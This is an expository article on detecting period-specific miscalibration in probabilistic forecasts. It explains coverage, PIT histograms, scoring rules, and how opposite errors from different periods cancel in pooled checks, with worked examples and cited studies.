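# Detecting period-specific miscalibration in probabilistic forecasts

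## Calibration, coverage and bias in a forecasting record

A probabilistic forecast states how likely different outcomes are, instead of naming a single outcome. Weather services issue such forecasts every day, and the Bank of England has published them for inflation since 1997. To judge a forecaster, analysts collect past forecasts with known outcomes and check their calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities agree with how often the events happened. Most checks pool the whole record, regardless of date. A pooled record can look well calibrated despite period-specific miscalibration, in which the forecasts err one way in some years and the opposite way in others.

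Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, examined 24-hour-ahead wind speed forecasts for Schwerin, a city in northern Germany, over close to 1,900 days between 2009 and March 2014. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the direction of the bias changed at the end of 2011. The earlier and later errors offset each other, so the standard chart for checking calibration (the PIT histogram, explained below) looked nearly flat over the full period, as it does for calibrated forecasts. Inflation forecasts can have the same problem. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, warn that a period of forecasts that are too low, followed by a period of forecasts that are too high, can produce a misleadingly flat chart.

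### Three forms of forecast

A farmer who expects a harvest of about 50 tonnes can express her uncertainty as a probability for a yes/no event, such as a 16% chance that the harvest exceeds 60 tonnes. She can also give an interval with a probability attached, such as an 80% chance that the harvest falls between 37 and 63 tonnes. Or she can give a full distribution, such as a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 50 tonnes and a standard deviation of 10.

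The other two can be calculated from the full distribution. The 16% is the area under the curve above 60 tonnes. The interval runs from the 10% quantile (the value with 10% of the probability below it) to the 90% quantile. It is called a central interval because it leaves equal probability on each side. The interval does not determine the full distribution, because many different curves put 80% of their probability between 37 and 63 tonnes.

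### Calibration and coverage

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) defines yes/no forecasts as calibrated if, for example, past events given a probability of about 80% happened about 80% of the time. If a forecaster gave 50 events an 80% probability, roughly 40 should have happened. A count of 30 would suggest overconfidence, and a count of 48 too much caution. A single forecast can't be checked this way, since an event with an 80% probability fails to happen one time in five.

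The nominal level of an interval is the probability the forecaster gives that the outcome will fall inside it. Coverage is the share of outcomes that do fall inside their intervals. Suppose a forecaster issues 40 successive forecasts, each with an 80% interval. If 32 outcomes fall inside, coverage is 32/40, or 80%, which matches the nominal level. If 26 fall inside, coverage is 65%. This is under-coverage, and it means the intervals were too narrow or in the wrong place. If 38 fall inside, coverage is 95%. This is over-coverage, and it means the intervals were wider than they needed to be.

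Coverage checks only one interval of each forecast distribution. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) points out that intervals can cover exactly 95% of outcomes while the probabilities for extreme events are badly wrong. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, found a related problem in 5,136 forecasts of wind speed at the Stateline wind energy centre in the US Pacific Northwest. The intervals from a standard time-series model covered 90.4% of outcomes at a nominal level of 90%, but 55.6% at a nominal level of 50%. Checking only the 90% intervals would have missed this over-coverage in the middle of the distributions.

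### Mean bias and sharpness

Mean bias is the average of outcome minus central forecast. If the farmer forecasts 50 tonnes in five successive years and harvests 58, 49, 61, 47 and 55, her errors are +8, −1, +11, −3 and +5, and the mean bias is +4 tonnes. The positive sign means that outcomes exceeded forecasts on average. The calculation does not use her stated uncertainty, and mean bias can be zero even when errors are large, because positive and negative errors can cancel.

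Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, and analysts usually measure it by the width of the intervals. An 80% interval of 45 to 55 tonnes is sharper than one of 37 to 63. Unlike calibration, sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so analysts can compute it before any outcome is known. It matters because a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. A farmer who issued the long-run distribution of her harvests as her forecast every spring, regardless of the weather, would be calibrated as long as that distribution stayed stable, but her forecasts would be of little help in planning.

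In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, two simulated forecasters had almost the same coverage but intervals of different widths. In each of 10,000 rounds, a random draw set the current state of affairs, and the outcome then scattered around that state with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knew the state and issued the correct distribution. The other, which they call climatological, ignored the state and issued the long-run distribution every time. The informed forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes and were 3.29 units wide, while the climatological forecaster's covered 90.7% and were 4.65 units wide. Gneiting and colleagues recommend seeking the sharpest forecasts available subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because anyone can make intervals narrower by ignoring uncertainty.

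### The PIT and its histogram

The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the probability that a forecast gave to values at or below the outcome. Suppose the farmer forecast her harvest with her normal curve, with mean 50 tonnes and standard deviation 10, and the harvest was 62 tonnes. That is 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and a normal curve has 88.5% of its area below that point, so the PIT is 0.885. A harvest of 35 tonnes, 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, would have given a PIT of 0.067.

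If the forecasts are calibrated, outcomes fall below the 10% quantile 10% of the time, below the 20% quantile 20% of the time, and so on for every level. Across many forecasts, the PIT values are then spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The PIT also determines coverage, because an outcome lies inside the 80% central interval exactly when its PIT is between 0.1 and 0.9. The harvest of 62 tonnes therefore counts as a hit and the harvest of 35 tonnes as a miss.

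A PIT histogram counts how many PIT values fall into each of several equal-width bins. With 40 forecasts and ten bins, a calibrated forecaster should have about four values per bin, though chance will cause some variation. The table gives invented counts for the main shapes, with less noise than a real record would have.

| Shape | PIT values per bin, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1 | Coverage of 80% interval | Usual meaning |
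|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 32 of 40 (80%) | Consistent with calibration |
| Tilted up to the right | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 8 | 32 of 40 (80%) | Forecasts too low |
| U | 9, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 | 22 of 40 (55%) | Distributions too narrow |
| Hump | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 7, 6, 4, 2, 1 | 38 of 40 (95%) | Distributions too wide |

A tilted PIT histogram means bias. PIT values pile up near 1 when outcomes run above the forecasts, and near 0 when they run below. Coverage in the tilted row is exactly 80%, but all eight misses were above the intervals, whereas a calibrated forecaster would expect about four on each side. A U shape means that too many outcomes landed in the tails, usually because the distributions were too narrow, though a mixture of forecasts that are too high and forecasts that are too low can also fill both ends. A hump means that outcomes stayed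 near the centre of distributions that were too wide. The Stateline time-series model had a hump-shaped histogram, consistent with its 55.6% coverage at the 50% level.

Gneiting and colleagues consider 10 or 20 bins generally adequate. For small samples, they consider it adequate to plot the cumulative share of PIT values against the straight line that uniform values would follow, which requires no bins.

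A flat histogram is necessary for good forecasts but does not guarantee them. The climatological forecaster in the simulation had one, although it ignored the current state. The simulation also includes a version of an example from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill. In each round, this forecaster picks at random one of three faulty distributions: one centred half a standard deviation too high, one centred half a standard deviation too low, and one with the right centre but a spread 30% too wide. None of the forecasts is correct, but their faults offset one another almost perfectly. As a result, the share of PIT values below any given level is within about 0.003 of what calibration requires, and the 90% intervals covered 89.5% of outcomes.

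### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram shows how well calibrated yes/no forecasts are. It plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis against the share of events that happened on the vertical axis, so calibrated forecasts lie on or near the diagonal. If events given a 30% probability happened 30% of the time, but events given 90% happened only 70% of the time, the 30% point is on the diagonal and the 90% point is well below it, which means the forecaster was overconfident at the high end.

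When the stated probabilities take many different values, analysts usually group them into bins, and the choice of bins can change the result. Dimitriadis and colleagues show this with daily forecasts of rain at Niamey, in Niger, from July to September 2016. For one set of forecasts, the diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins differ drastically. They instead derive the bins from the data, assuming only that events with higher stated probabilities should not happen less often. Their procedure sorts the forecasts by probability and treats each distinct value as a group. Whenever a group has a lower event frequency than the group before it, the procedure merges the two, until the frequencies never fall from one group to the next.

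The procedure was applied to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' rain forecasts for Niamey. It put all forecasts between about 40% and 81% into one group, in which it rained 48% of the time. In the group between about 17% and 38%, it rained 12.5% of the time. The forecasts in both groups were mostly too high. With only 86 forecasts, some of the departure from the diagonal could be chance, so the authors draw bands showing how far calibrated forecasts would plausibly deviate from it.

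### Proper scoring rules

Charts show what kind of error a forecaster makes. To rank forecasters, one needs a single number, and a scoring rule supplies it by assigning a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome. Write *x* for the stated probability, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two most common rules are:

Brier score: (*x* − *y*)²

Log score: −*y* log *x* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *x*)

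Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score. A forecast of 80% has a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The corresponding log scores, using natural logarithms, are 0.22 and 1.61. The log score penalizes misplaced near-certainty much more heavily. If an event forecast at 99% does not happen, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log score is 4.61.

A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives a forecaster the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if stating anything else gives a higher one. Both of these rules are strictly proper. Under the Brier score, if the true probability is *p*, the expected penalty for stating *x* is (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest only at *x* = *p*. With a true probability of 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.25 for stating 90%.

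Proper scores reward sharpness as well as calibration, so they can separate forecasters whose PIT histograms look the same. For a full distribution, the log score is the negative logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome. In the simulation above, the informed forecaster averaged 1.41, Hamill's forecaster 1.52 and the climatological forecaster 1.75.

However, a score mixes calibration with other things. Dimitriadis and colleagues split the average score into miscalibration, minus discrimination (the ability to tell events from non-events), plus the inherent uncertainty of the questions. Uncertainty can be the largest term. A forecaster who states 50% for fair coin tosses and one who states 90% for events that happen 90% of the time are both perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second averages 0.09. A worse score in one year may therefore mean only that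 the questions were harder that year.

### What a hit rate leaves out

The hit rate is the share of forecasts counted as correct. For interval forecasts it is the same as coverage and can be compared with the intervals' nominal level. Plain predictions may have no stated probability to compare it with. If a commentator makes 100 yes/no predictions and 70 come true, her hit rate is 70%, but this doesn't show whether she was well calibrated. If she had stated 70% each time, she would have been calibrated overall. At 95% she would have been badly overconfident, and at 55% too cautious. The Brier scores would be 0.21, 0.27 and 0.23 respectively.

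Analysts commonly count a forecast as correct when the stated probability was on the right side of 50%, which ignores how far from 50% it was. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that this count is therefore proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who states 51% for a set of events gets the same hit rate as one who states 99% for the same events.

### The order of the forecasts

In the earlier example of 40 forecasts with 80% intervals, 32 were hits. The eight misses could have come at a steady rate of one in every five forecasts, or all among the first 20, and coverage would be 80% either way. Mean bias is an average and the PIT histogram is a set of counts, so shuffling the dates changes neither. Hamill's forecaster would have had the same nearly flat histogram if the three faults had come in long stretches instead of alternating at random.

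Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, complained that most of the literature tested only whether coverage was right overall. Under his stricter framework, as Diebold (2018) summarizes it in *Peter Christoffersen and Forecast Evaluation*, the hits and misses of one-step-ahead forecasts must have the right average and also be independent over time, so that past misses don't help predict the next one. Likewise, PIT values must be uniform and independent. Coverage, mean bias and the PIT histogram all ignore the order of the forecasts, so they can check only the averages and the overall distribution.

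## How errors from different periods cancel in a total

### Coverage

Pooled coverage is a weighted average of the coverage in each period. Suppose a record of *N* forecasts has two periods, with *n*₁ forecasts and coverage *c*₁ in the first, and *n*₂ forecasts and coverage *c*₂ in the second. Then

Pooled coverage = (*n*₁/*N*) × *c*₁ + (*n*₂/*N*) × *c*₂

Each additional period adds one such term. Suppose that all eight misses in the earlier record of 40 forecasts with 80% intervals came among the first 20 forecasts.

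| | Forecasts | Hits | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Second period | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Pooled record | 40 | 32 | 80% |

The intervals were too narrow or in the wrong place in the first period and wider than necessary in the second, yet pooled coverage equals the nominal level exactly. (Whether chance alone could produce a gap this large is a matter for the significance tests in a later section.)

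Coverage errors cancel in the total when their average, weighted by the number of forecasts in each period, is zero. Here, coverage is 20 points below the nominal level in the first period and 20 points above it in the second. Because coverage can't exceed 100%, 80% intervals can be at most 20 points too high, and the second period is already at that limit. With 95% intervals the limit is 5 points, so a period that fell 20 points short would need to be followed by four times as many forecasts, all of them hits, for the total to match the nominal level.

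Pooled coverage also depends on how many forecasts come from each period. If the same forecaster had issued 30 forecasts in the first period and 10 in the second, with her coverage in each period unchanged, her pooled coverage would have been 70%. With 10 in the first and 30 in the second, it would have been 90%. She would look overconfident in the first case and too cautious in the second.

### Mean bias and yes/no forecasts

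Mean bias follows the same formula. If outcomes average 6 tonnes above the central forecasts over 20 forecasts and 6 tonnes below them over the next 20, the pooled mean bias is zero. Unlike coverage, errors have no upper limit, so a short period of large errors can offset a long period of small ones. For example, an average error of +18 tonnes over 10 forecasts cancels an average error of −6 tonnes over 30.

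Forecasts with a mean bias of zero can still have the wrong coverage. Suppose the farmer from the previous section uses a normal curve with the correct standard deviation of 10 tonnes, but centres it 6 tonnes too low in the first period and 6 tonnes too high in the second. Her 80% intervals then cover about 72% of outcomes in each period, and so in total. An analyst who saw a mean bias of zero and coverage of 72% would probably conclude that her intervals were too narrow and advise her to widen them, even though they were the right width and the error was in where she centred them.

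Errors in yes/no forecasts from different periods can cancel within a single bin of a reliability diagram. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% probability to each of 20 events in one period and 20 in the next. If 18 of the first 20 happen (90%) and 10 of the second 20 happen (50%), she was too cautious in the first period and overconfident in the second. Across both periods, 28 of the 40 events happened, or 70%, so the bin's point lies exactly on the diagonal.

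### PIT histograms

Whole histograms can cancel too. The PIT density is the smooth curve that a PIT histogram approaches as the number of forecasts grows, scaled so that calibrated forecasts have a density of 1 everywhere. Suppose the density is 2*u* in the first period, where *u* is the PIT value. This is a straight line rising from 0 to 2, and it means that the forecasts were too low. In the second period the density is 2(1 − *u*), which falls from 2 to 0. With equal numbers of forecasts in the two periods, the pooled density is

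½ × 2*u* + ½ × 2(1 − *u*) = *u* + 1 − *u* = 1

at every value of *u*. The pooled histogram is perfectly uniform.

A U shape and a hump can cancel in the same way. The density 6*u*(1 − *u*) is a hump that is 1.5 high in the middle and 0 at the ends. The density 2 − 6*u*(1 − *u*) is a U, and the average of the two is again 1. The table gives the expected counts in ten bins if each period contains 1,000 forecasts.

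| PIT density | Expected count per bin, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1 | Coverage of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2*u* | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90, 110, 130, 150, 170, 190 | 80% |
| 2(1 − *u*) | 190, 170, 150, 130, 110, 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 80% |
| Both tilts pooled | 200 in every bin | 80% |
| 2 − 6*u*(1 − *u*) | 172, 124, 88, 64, 52, 52, 64, 88, 124, 172 | 65.6% |
| 6*u*(1 − *u*) | 28, 76, 112, 136, 148, 148, 136, 112, 76, 28 | 94.4% |
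| U and hump pooled | 200 in every bin | 80% |

Comparing coverage between the periods would reveal the U and the hump but not the two tilts, because a straight-line tilt leaves the coverage of every central interval unchanged. The tilt instead shifts misses from one side of the interval to the other. In the first period, 19% of outcomes land above the central 80% interval and 1% below it, and in the second period these shares swap.

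Ordinary biases rarely cancel this neatly. If normal forecasts with the correct spread are half a standard deviation too high in one period and half a standard deviation too low in another, the pooled PIT density is about 0.88 in the middle and 1.20 at a PIT of 0.05, which is a shallow U. Hamill's forecaster, described in the previous section, has both of these biases and also issues some distributions that are 30% too wide. The wide distributions alone have a PIT density of 1.30 in the middle and 0.51 at a PIT of 0.05. When the three sets are pooled in equal shares, the density is 1.02 in the middle and 0.97 at a PIT of 0.05, which is nearly flat.

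Hamill showed in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) that an unreliable ensemble can still produce a flat rank histogram. An ensemble is a set of forecasts from repeated runs of a weather model. A rank histogram, the equivalent of a PIT histogram, shows how often each possible number of those forecasts falls below the outcome. Hamill also warned that a U shape, which forecasters usually read as too little spread, can be a sign of conditional bias, a bias that depends on the circumstances.

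### The unfocused forecaster

Hamill's histogram is only nearly flat. Gneiting and colleagues constructed an "unfocused" forecaster whose PIT values are exactly uniform in the long run, although none of its forecasts is correct. As in their other simulations, the outcome follows a normal curve centred on a known state, with a standard deviation of 1. Each forecast is an equal mixture of this correct curve and a copy shifted one unit up or down, with a coin toss deciding the direction for each forecast.

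In this short proof, we measure all values from the current state and write Φ(*x*) for the probability that the outcome falls below *x*.

- When the extra curve is too high, the forecast probability of an outcome below *x* is *p* = ½[Φ(*x*) + Φ(*x* − 1)].
- When the extra curve is too low, the forecast gives the same probability *p* to an outcome below *x* − 1.
- The PIT is therefore below *p* with probability Φ(*x*) in the first case and Φ(*x* − 1) in the second.
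- Each case occurs half the time, so the overall probability is ½[Φ(*x*) + Φ(*x* − 1)], which is *p* again.

Overall, the PIT is thus below any level *p* with probability *p*, as it should be for calibrated forecasts. But within each case, the PIT values are far from uniform. They average about 0.37 when the extra curve is too high and 0.63 when it is too low, instead of 0.5.

Arnold and colleagues adapted the example to a sequence of forecasts and found that, with an independent coin toss each time, the PIT values are also independent, so past values don't help predict the next error. If the forecaster instead erred in one direction for a year and in the other direction for the next, the histogram over both years would be just as flat, but low PIT values would cluster in one year and high ones in the other. This clustering makes period-specific miscalibration detectable in principle.

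Arnold and colleagues describe how an analyst can miss it in practice. A weather forecaster updates her prediction model, collects a year of daily forecasts, and plans to check the PIT histogram at the end. If the bias changes direction in the second half of the year, the full-year histogram may look close to uniform, and she will not discover the problem. Looking earlier creates a different difficulty. If she happens to notice a strong bias after six months and tests it then, an ordinary p-value is invalid, because the data influenced her choice of when to stop. She could plan separate tests for parts of the year, but she usually doesn't know in advance when the errors will change. (E-values, which a later section explains, allow her to test as she goes.)

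### What the log score retains

The errors in the two tilted periods cancel in the histogram, but each forecast still has a worse expected log score than the correct distribution would have had. To see how much worse, let *g* be the true density of the outcome and *f* the forecast density. An outcome *y* has a PIT of *u*, and the PIT density at that point is π(*u*) = *g*(*y*)/*f*(*y*). It exceeds 1 wherever outcomes land more often than the forecast implied. Taking logarithms gives

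ln *g*(*y*) − ln *f*(*y*) = ln π(*u*)

The left side is the log-score penalty for using the forecast instead of the true distribution, so the expected penalty is the average of ln π(*u*). This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the PIT distribution from uniformity, and it is zero only if the PIT is uniform. Wu and Griffin (2026) use this identity in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* to measure how much a forecaster could gain by correcting her distributions.

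For the first period, π(*u*) = 2*u*, and the expected penalty is

∫ 2*u* ln(2*u*) d*u* = ln 2 × ∫ 2*u* d*u* + ∫ 2*u* ln *u* d*u* = ln 2 − ½ ≈ 0.193

with all integrals running from 0 to 1. The unit is the nat, the unit of log scores that use natural logarithms. By symmetry, the second period has the same expected penalty. The pooled PIT density is 1, however, and ln 1 = 0, so the divergence of the pooled histogram from uniformity is zero. The forecaster loses 0.193 nats per forecast in both periods, and nothing in the histogram reflects it. The U and the hump cost about 0.096 and 0.125 nats respectively, and leave no trace in the pooled histogram either.

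In general, the average loss splits into two parts:

Average loss = divergence of the pooled PIT from uniformity + average divergence of each period's PIT from the pooled PIT

The pooled histogram reflects only the first part. In the two-tilt example, the first part is zero and the second is 0.193.

An analyst cannot find the problem from the pooled log score, because she observes only the forecaster's score and not the score that the true distribution would have received. Suppose the true standard deviation of harvests around their predictable level is 10 tonnes. Perfect forecasts would average a log score of 3.72, and forecasts with the two tilts would average 3.91. A constant bias of 6.2 tonnes would also give 3.91, as would distributions that were always about 67% too wide, or perfect forecasts of a less predictable harvest with a standard deviation of 12.1 tonnes. Splitting the score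 by period would not help either, because the tilts worsen it by the same amount in both periods.

The yes/no example has the same problem. The forecaster who stated 70% throughout has a Brier score of 0.21, the same score she would have received if 70% of the events had happened in each period. Had she stated 90% in the first period and 50% in the second, her score would have averaged 0.17. Calculating this missed improvement of 0.04 requires the event frequency in each period.

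### One correction for the whole record

Analysts often recalibrate a forecaster's future forecasts, meaning they correct them using her past record. If only 70% of outcomes fell below her 80% quantiles, they can relabel those quantiles as 70% quantiles and do the same at every other level. Wu and Griffin point out that a correction fitted once removes the sample's average miscalibration, so it is inaccurate in every period whose miscalibration differs from that average.

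Correcting every forecast by the pooled bias can make the forecasts for one period worse. Suppose outcomes exceed the farmer's central forecasts by 8 tonnes on average in the first 20 years and fall short by 2 tonnes in the next 20, giving a mean bias of +3 tonnes. Raising every forecast by 3 tonnes brings the pooled bias to zero, but leaves the forecasts on average 5 tonnes too low in the first period and 5 tonnes too high in the second, where they were only 2 tonnes too high before. When the errors cancel completely, as in the running example, the pooled bias is already zero, so there is no sign in the pooled record that the forecasts need correcting.

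Wu and Griffin tested this in a simulation that combined the distributions of 20 simulated forecasters into a single forecast over about 2,000 steps. The forecasters' central predictions almost coincided in some stretches and were widely scattered in others. These two kinds of stretch distorted the combined forecast in opposite ways, and its overall PIT histogram was close to flat. A static correction, refitted from time to time on all past data, barely changed the forecast. An adaptive correction, adjusted after every outcome in the direction that would have most improved the latest forecast, scored better than the static one in all ten repetitions. Its advantage was 0.072 to 0.091 nats per step, depending on the family of corrections used.

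But in the other six scenarios, the same adaptive method did worse than the static one, by 0.011 to 0.022 nats per step. In some of them the miscalibration was constant, so the static correction could use all the past data while the adaptive one kept fluctuating around the right answer. In others the miscalibration did change, but most of it was persistent and the rest drifted too gradually for the adaptive method to catch up. Wu and Griffin also corrected quarterly forecasts of US inflation from 1961 to 2014. These forecasts tended to be too high, and the best static correction improved on them by 0.032 nats per quarter, compared with 0.026 for its adaptive counterpart. Adapting helps when the errors of different periods are large, lasting and in opposite directions, which is also when a pooled check is most misleading.

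Correcting forecasts separately for different periods does not help if the data are split in the wrong place. Arnold and colleagues examined temperature forecasts for Helgoland, a German island in the North Sea, which they had corrected separately for April to September and October to March. The corrected forecasts were still biased from January to June, when temperatures were often higher than forecast, but were relatively well calibrated from July to December. Each half-year used to fit the correction contained three months from each of these periods.

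### Procedures that aim for long-run coverage

Some forecasting procedures adjust their intervals to keep average coverage on target, which can cause under-coverage in one period and over-coverage in the next. The best-known example is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Conformal methods build intervals from past errors. For an 80% interval, the basic method finds the error size that 80% of past errors did not exceed and extends the interval that far on either side of the new prediction. This works if future errors are like past ones, but not if outcomes become harder to predict.

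Gibbs and Candès therefore let the level vary. Let α be the target miss rate, which is 0.2 for an 80% interval, and let α*ₜ* be the miss rate that the method uses to build interval *t*. After each outcome, the update is

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*)

where err*ₜ* is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is a small positive number that sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.2, a miss lowers α*ₜ* by 0.8γ, which makes the next interval wider. A hit raises it by 0.2γ, which makes the next interval narrower. Four hits undo one miss.

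Coverage must then approach its target in the long run, whatever the data. If α*ₜ* falls below zero, the method issues an interval that contains every possible value, which can't miss, so α*ₜ* rises again. If α*ₜ* exceeds 1, the interval is empty, a miss is certain, and α*ₜ* falls. Because α*ₜ* can never drift far from the range between 0 and 1, hits and misses must balance in the proportion set by α. After *T* forecasts, the average miss rate differs from α by at most

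(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (*T*γ)

The guarantee applies only to this average. In the running example, the eight misses of the first period would lower α*ₜ* by 6.4γ and the 12 hits would raise it by 2.4γ, a net fall of 4γ. The 20 hits of the second period would then raise it by 4γ, so 60% coverage followed by 100% coverage would return it to its starting value. Such a record could arise if outcomes suddenly became more variable and later became less so. The intervals would be too narrow at first, widen with each miss, and stay too wide for a while after the variability fell.

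Gibbs and Candès note that coverage may be biased in particular states of the environment, and that their bound on the long-run miss rate gives no information about coverage at a single time step. The bound is also loose in short records. With the settings in their experiments (a target miss rate of 10% and γ = 0.005), it guarantees only that the average miss rate after 1,000 forecasts is within about 18 percentage points of the target. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes average coverage over the data stream as a weaker guarantee than those available under stricter assumptions about the data.

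In practice the method can do much better than its guarantee. Gibbs and Candès applied it to the daily volatility of 12 stocks and tracked coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. Coverage stayed about as close to 90% as it would have if hits and misses were independent, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when intervals with a fixed level failed. But when they stopped dividing each error by the predicted volatility, coverage swung much further from 90%, although the long-run guarantee was the same. Coverage over shorter windows is therefore a better test of whether such a procedure worked than total coverage, which the procedure forces towards its target.

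### Calibration as a long-run property

One could object that none of this is miscalibration. Gneiting and colleagues define forecasts as probabilistically calibrated if the average probability of an outcome below the forecast's *p* quantile approaches *p* as the number of forecasts grows without bound. A forecaster who alternated forever between equal periods of opposite tilts would satisfy this definition. On this view, stretches of bad forecasts don't matter if their errors cancel in the total.

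The objection is correct about the definition, but people who rely on forecasts use only a finite number of them. Suppose the running example is weekly forecasts of a city's demand for road salt, 20 in each of two winters. A contractor who supplies the city in the first winter plans for demand to fall outside the 80% interval in four weeks, but it does so in eight, so coverage is 60%. Better coverage the next winter doesn't make up for his losses. A second contractor takes over that winter, when coverage is 100%, and prepares for a wider range of demand than he needed to. The pooled coverage of 80% would be a fair description only for someone who used the forecasts in both winters and for whom a miss cost the same in each.

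Forecasts may fail in the periods that matter most. Grob and colleagues evaluated monthly inflation forecasts and found that calibration failures were concentrated in distinct episodes. Bayesian vector autoregressions, which forecast several economic series together, were overconfident. Their US forecasts failed most clearly in the financial crisis of 2008–2009, and their euro-area forecasts when inflation surged after the pandemic. A central bank setting interest rates during such an episode needs to know how reliable its forecasts are then, and an average that includes the calm years is a poor guide to that.

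Some definitions of calibration are stricter. Arnold and colleagues require each one-step-ahead PIT value to be uniform given all the earlier ones, so the condition applies to every forecast instead of to a limit. A forecaster with long periods of opposite tilts fails it, because a run of high PIT values makes another high value more likely. Gneiting and colleagues use "complete" calibration to mean that every subsequence of the forecasts is calibrated, including the one made up of all the forecasts from periods of one kind. Taken literally, this is too strict, because even a perfect forecaster has misses, and a subsequence of only those misses would have a coverage of zero. The requirement is reasonable only for subsequences that the analyst selects without using the outcomes.

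## Ways to divide a track record into periods

An analyst who defines periods without using the outcomes can still divide the same record in several reasonable ways, and these divisions can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Which date counts

A forecast has at least three dates: the day the forecaster makes it, the day the question closes to new and revised forecasts, and the day of the outcome. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asks anyone who submits a question to specify a closing date and an expected resolution date, when the answer should be known.

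In the running example of 40 forecasts with 80% intervals, all eight misses were among the first 20. Suppose the forecaster made those 20 before 2022 and the other 20 afterwards, and that some of the early questions were still open or awaiting their outcome when 2022 began.

| Forecast made | Question closed | Outcome | Forecasts | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | Before 2022 | Before 2022 | 10 | 10 |
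| Before 2022 | Before 2022 | From 2022 | 4 | 1 |
| Before 2022 | From 2022 | From 2022 | 6 | 1 |
| From 2022 | From 2022 | From 2022 | 20 | 20 |

Coverage in the two periods then depends on the date the analyst uses.

| Date used | Coverage before 2022 | Coverage from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast made | 12 of 20 (60%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Question closed | 11 of 14 (79%) | 21 of 26 (81%) |
| Outcome | 10 of 10 (100%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |

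An analyst who wants to find out whether the forecaster changed should group forecasts by the date they were made, because forecasts from the same period rely on similar knowledge and methods. Grouping by outcome date is better for finding out whether the world changed, because outcomes from the same period arose under similar conditions. The closing date is useful when forecasters can revise their forecasts until a question closes and the analyst wants to judge the final versions.

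In this record, all eight misses came from forecasts made before 2022 with outcomes after it. This suggests that something unexpected happened around the start of 2022 and that the forecaster then adapted. Grouping by forecast date or outcome date alone would not show this pattern, so an analyst with enough forecasts should group them by both.

The dates in a platform's database can be unreliable for sorting questions into periods. Metaculus warns that the resolution date it lists is often only approximate. Its moderators can also move a question's closing time earlier if the answer became clear before the planned date. The recorded closing date may therefore depend on the outcome, so the originally planned date is safer.

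If forecasters revise their forecasts, the analyst also has to decide which version to use. Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, used the community's forecast a quarter of the way from each question's opening to its closing. This counted each question once and avoided late forecasts, made when the answer may already be obvious. The choice makes a large difference. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* compares probabilities at three points in each market's life. They clustered around 50% three days after a market's creation, and near 0% and 100% three days before its resolution. An analyst who used early forecasts for one period and late forecasts for another would find a change even if the forecasters had behaved the same way throughout.

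### Where to put the boundaries

An outside event, such as the introduction of a new forecasting model or a change in a platform's rules, can serve as a boundary if the analyst chooses it before she looks at the outcomes. These periods are easy to interpret, but they can contain very different numbers of forecasts. Another problem is that people often remember an event because forecasts failed around it. For example, an analyst who splits a record of inflation forecasts at the 2008 financial crisis has a good idea of what she will find before she opens the data.

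Alternatively, she can put the same number of forecasts in each period, which makes coverage about equally noisy in all of them. Coverage is still very noisy if each period has few forecasts. If the true coverage is 80%, a period of ten forecasts has a 12% chance of containing six hits or fewer. If she divides a record of 40 forecasts into four such periods, there is a 40% chance that at least one has six hits or fewer, even though the true coverage never changed.

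Calendar periods are a third possibility, and they leave the analyst less freedom to choose a convenient boundary. Arnold and colleagues divided their German weather forecasts into half-years and compared the PIT density in each half-year with that of all the earlier data. The old error has persisted if both densities depart from a flat line in the same way, and the bias has reversed if they tilt in opposite directions.

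### Rolling and kernel-weighted windows

Instead of fixing boundaries, an analyst can estimate coverage at each date from the forecasts around it. Let *tᵢ* be the date of forecast *i*, and let *zᵢ* be 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Locally weighted coverage at date *t* is

*ĉ*(*t*) = Σ *wᵢ*(*t*) *zᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*(*t*), where *wᵢ*(*t*) = *K*((*tᵢ* − *t*)/*h*)

The kernel *K* is a function that sets a forecast's weight according to its distance from *t*, and the bandwidth *h* sets the scale of that distance. A rolling window gives every forecast inside it a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. A triangular kernel gives full weight to a forecast at *t* and steadily less to those further away.

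Unequal weights make the estimate noisier than a plain average of the same number of forecasts. The equivalent number of equally weighted forecasts is (Σ*wᵢ*)²/Σ*wᵢ*². If the forecasts are evenly spaced and a triangular kernel reaches zero ten forecasts away on either side, 19 forecasts have some weight, but the estimate is about as noisy as a plain average of 15.

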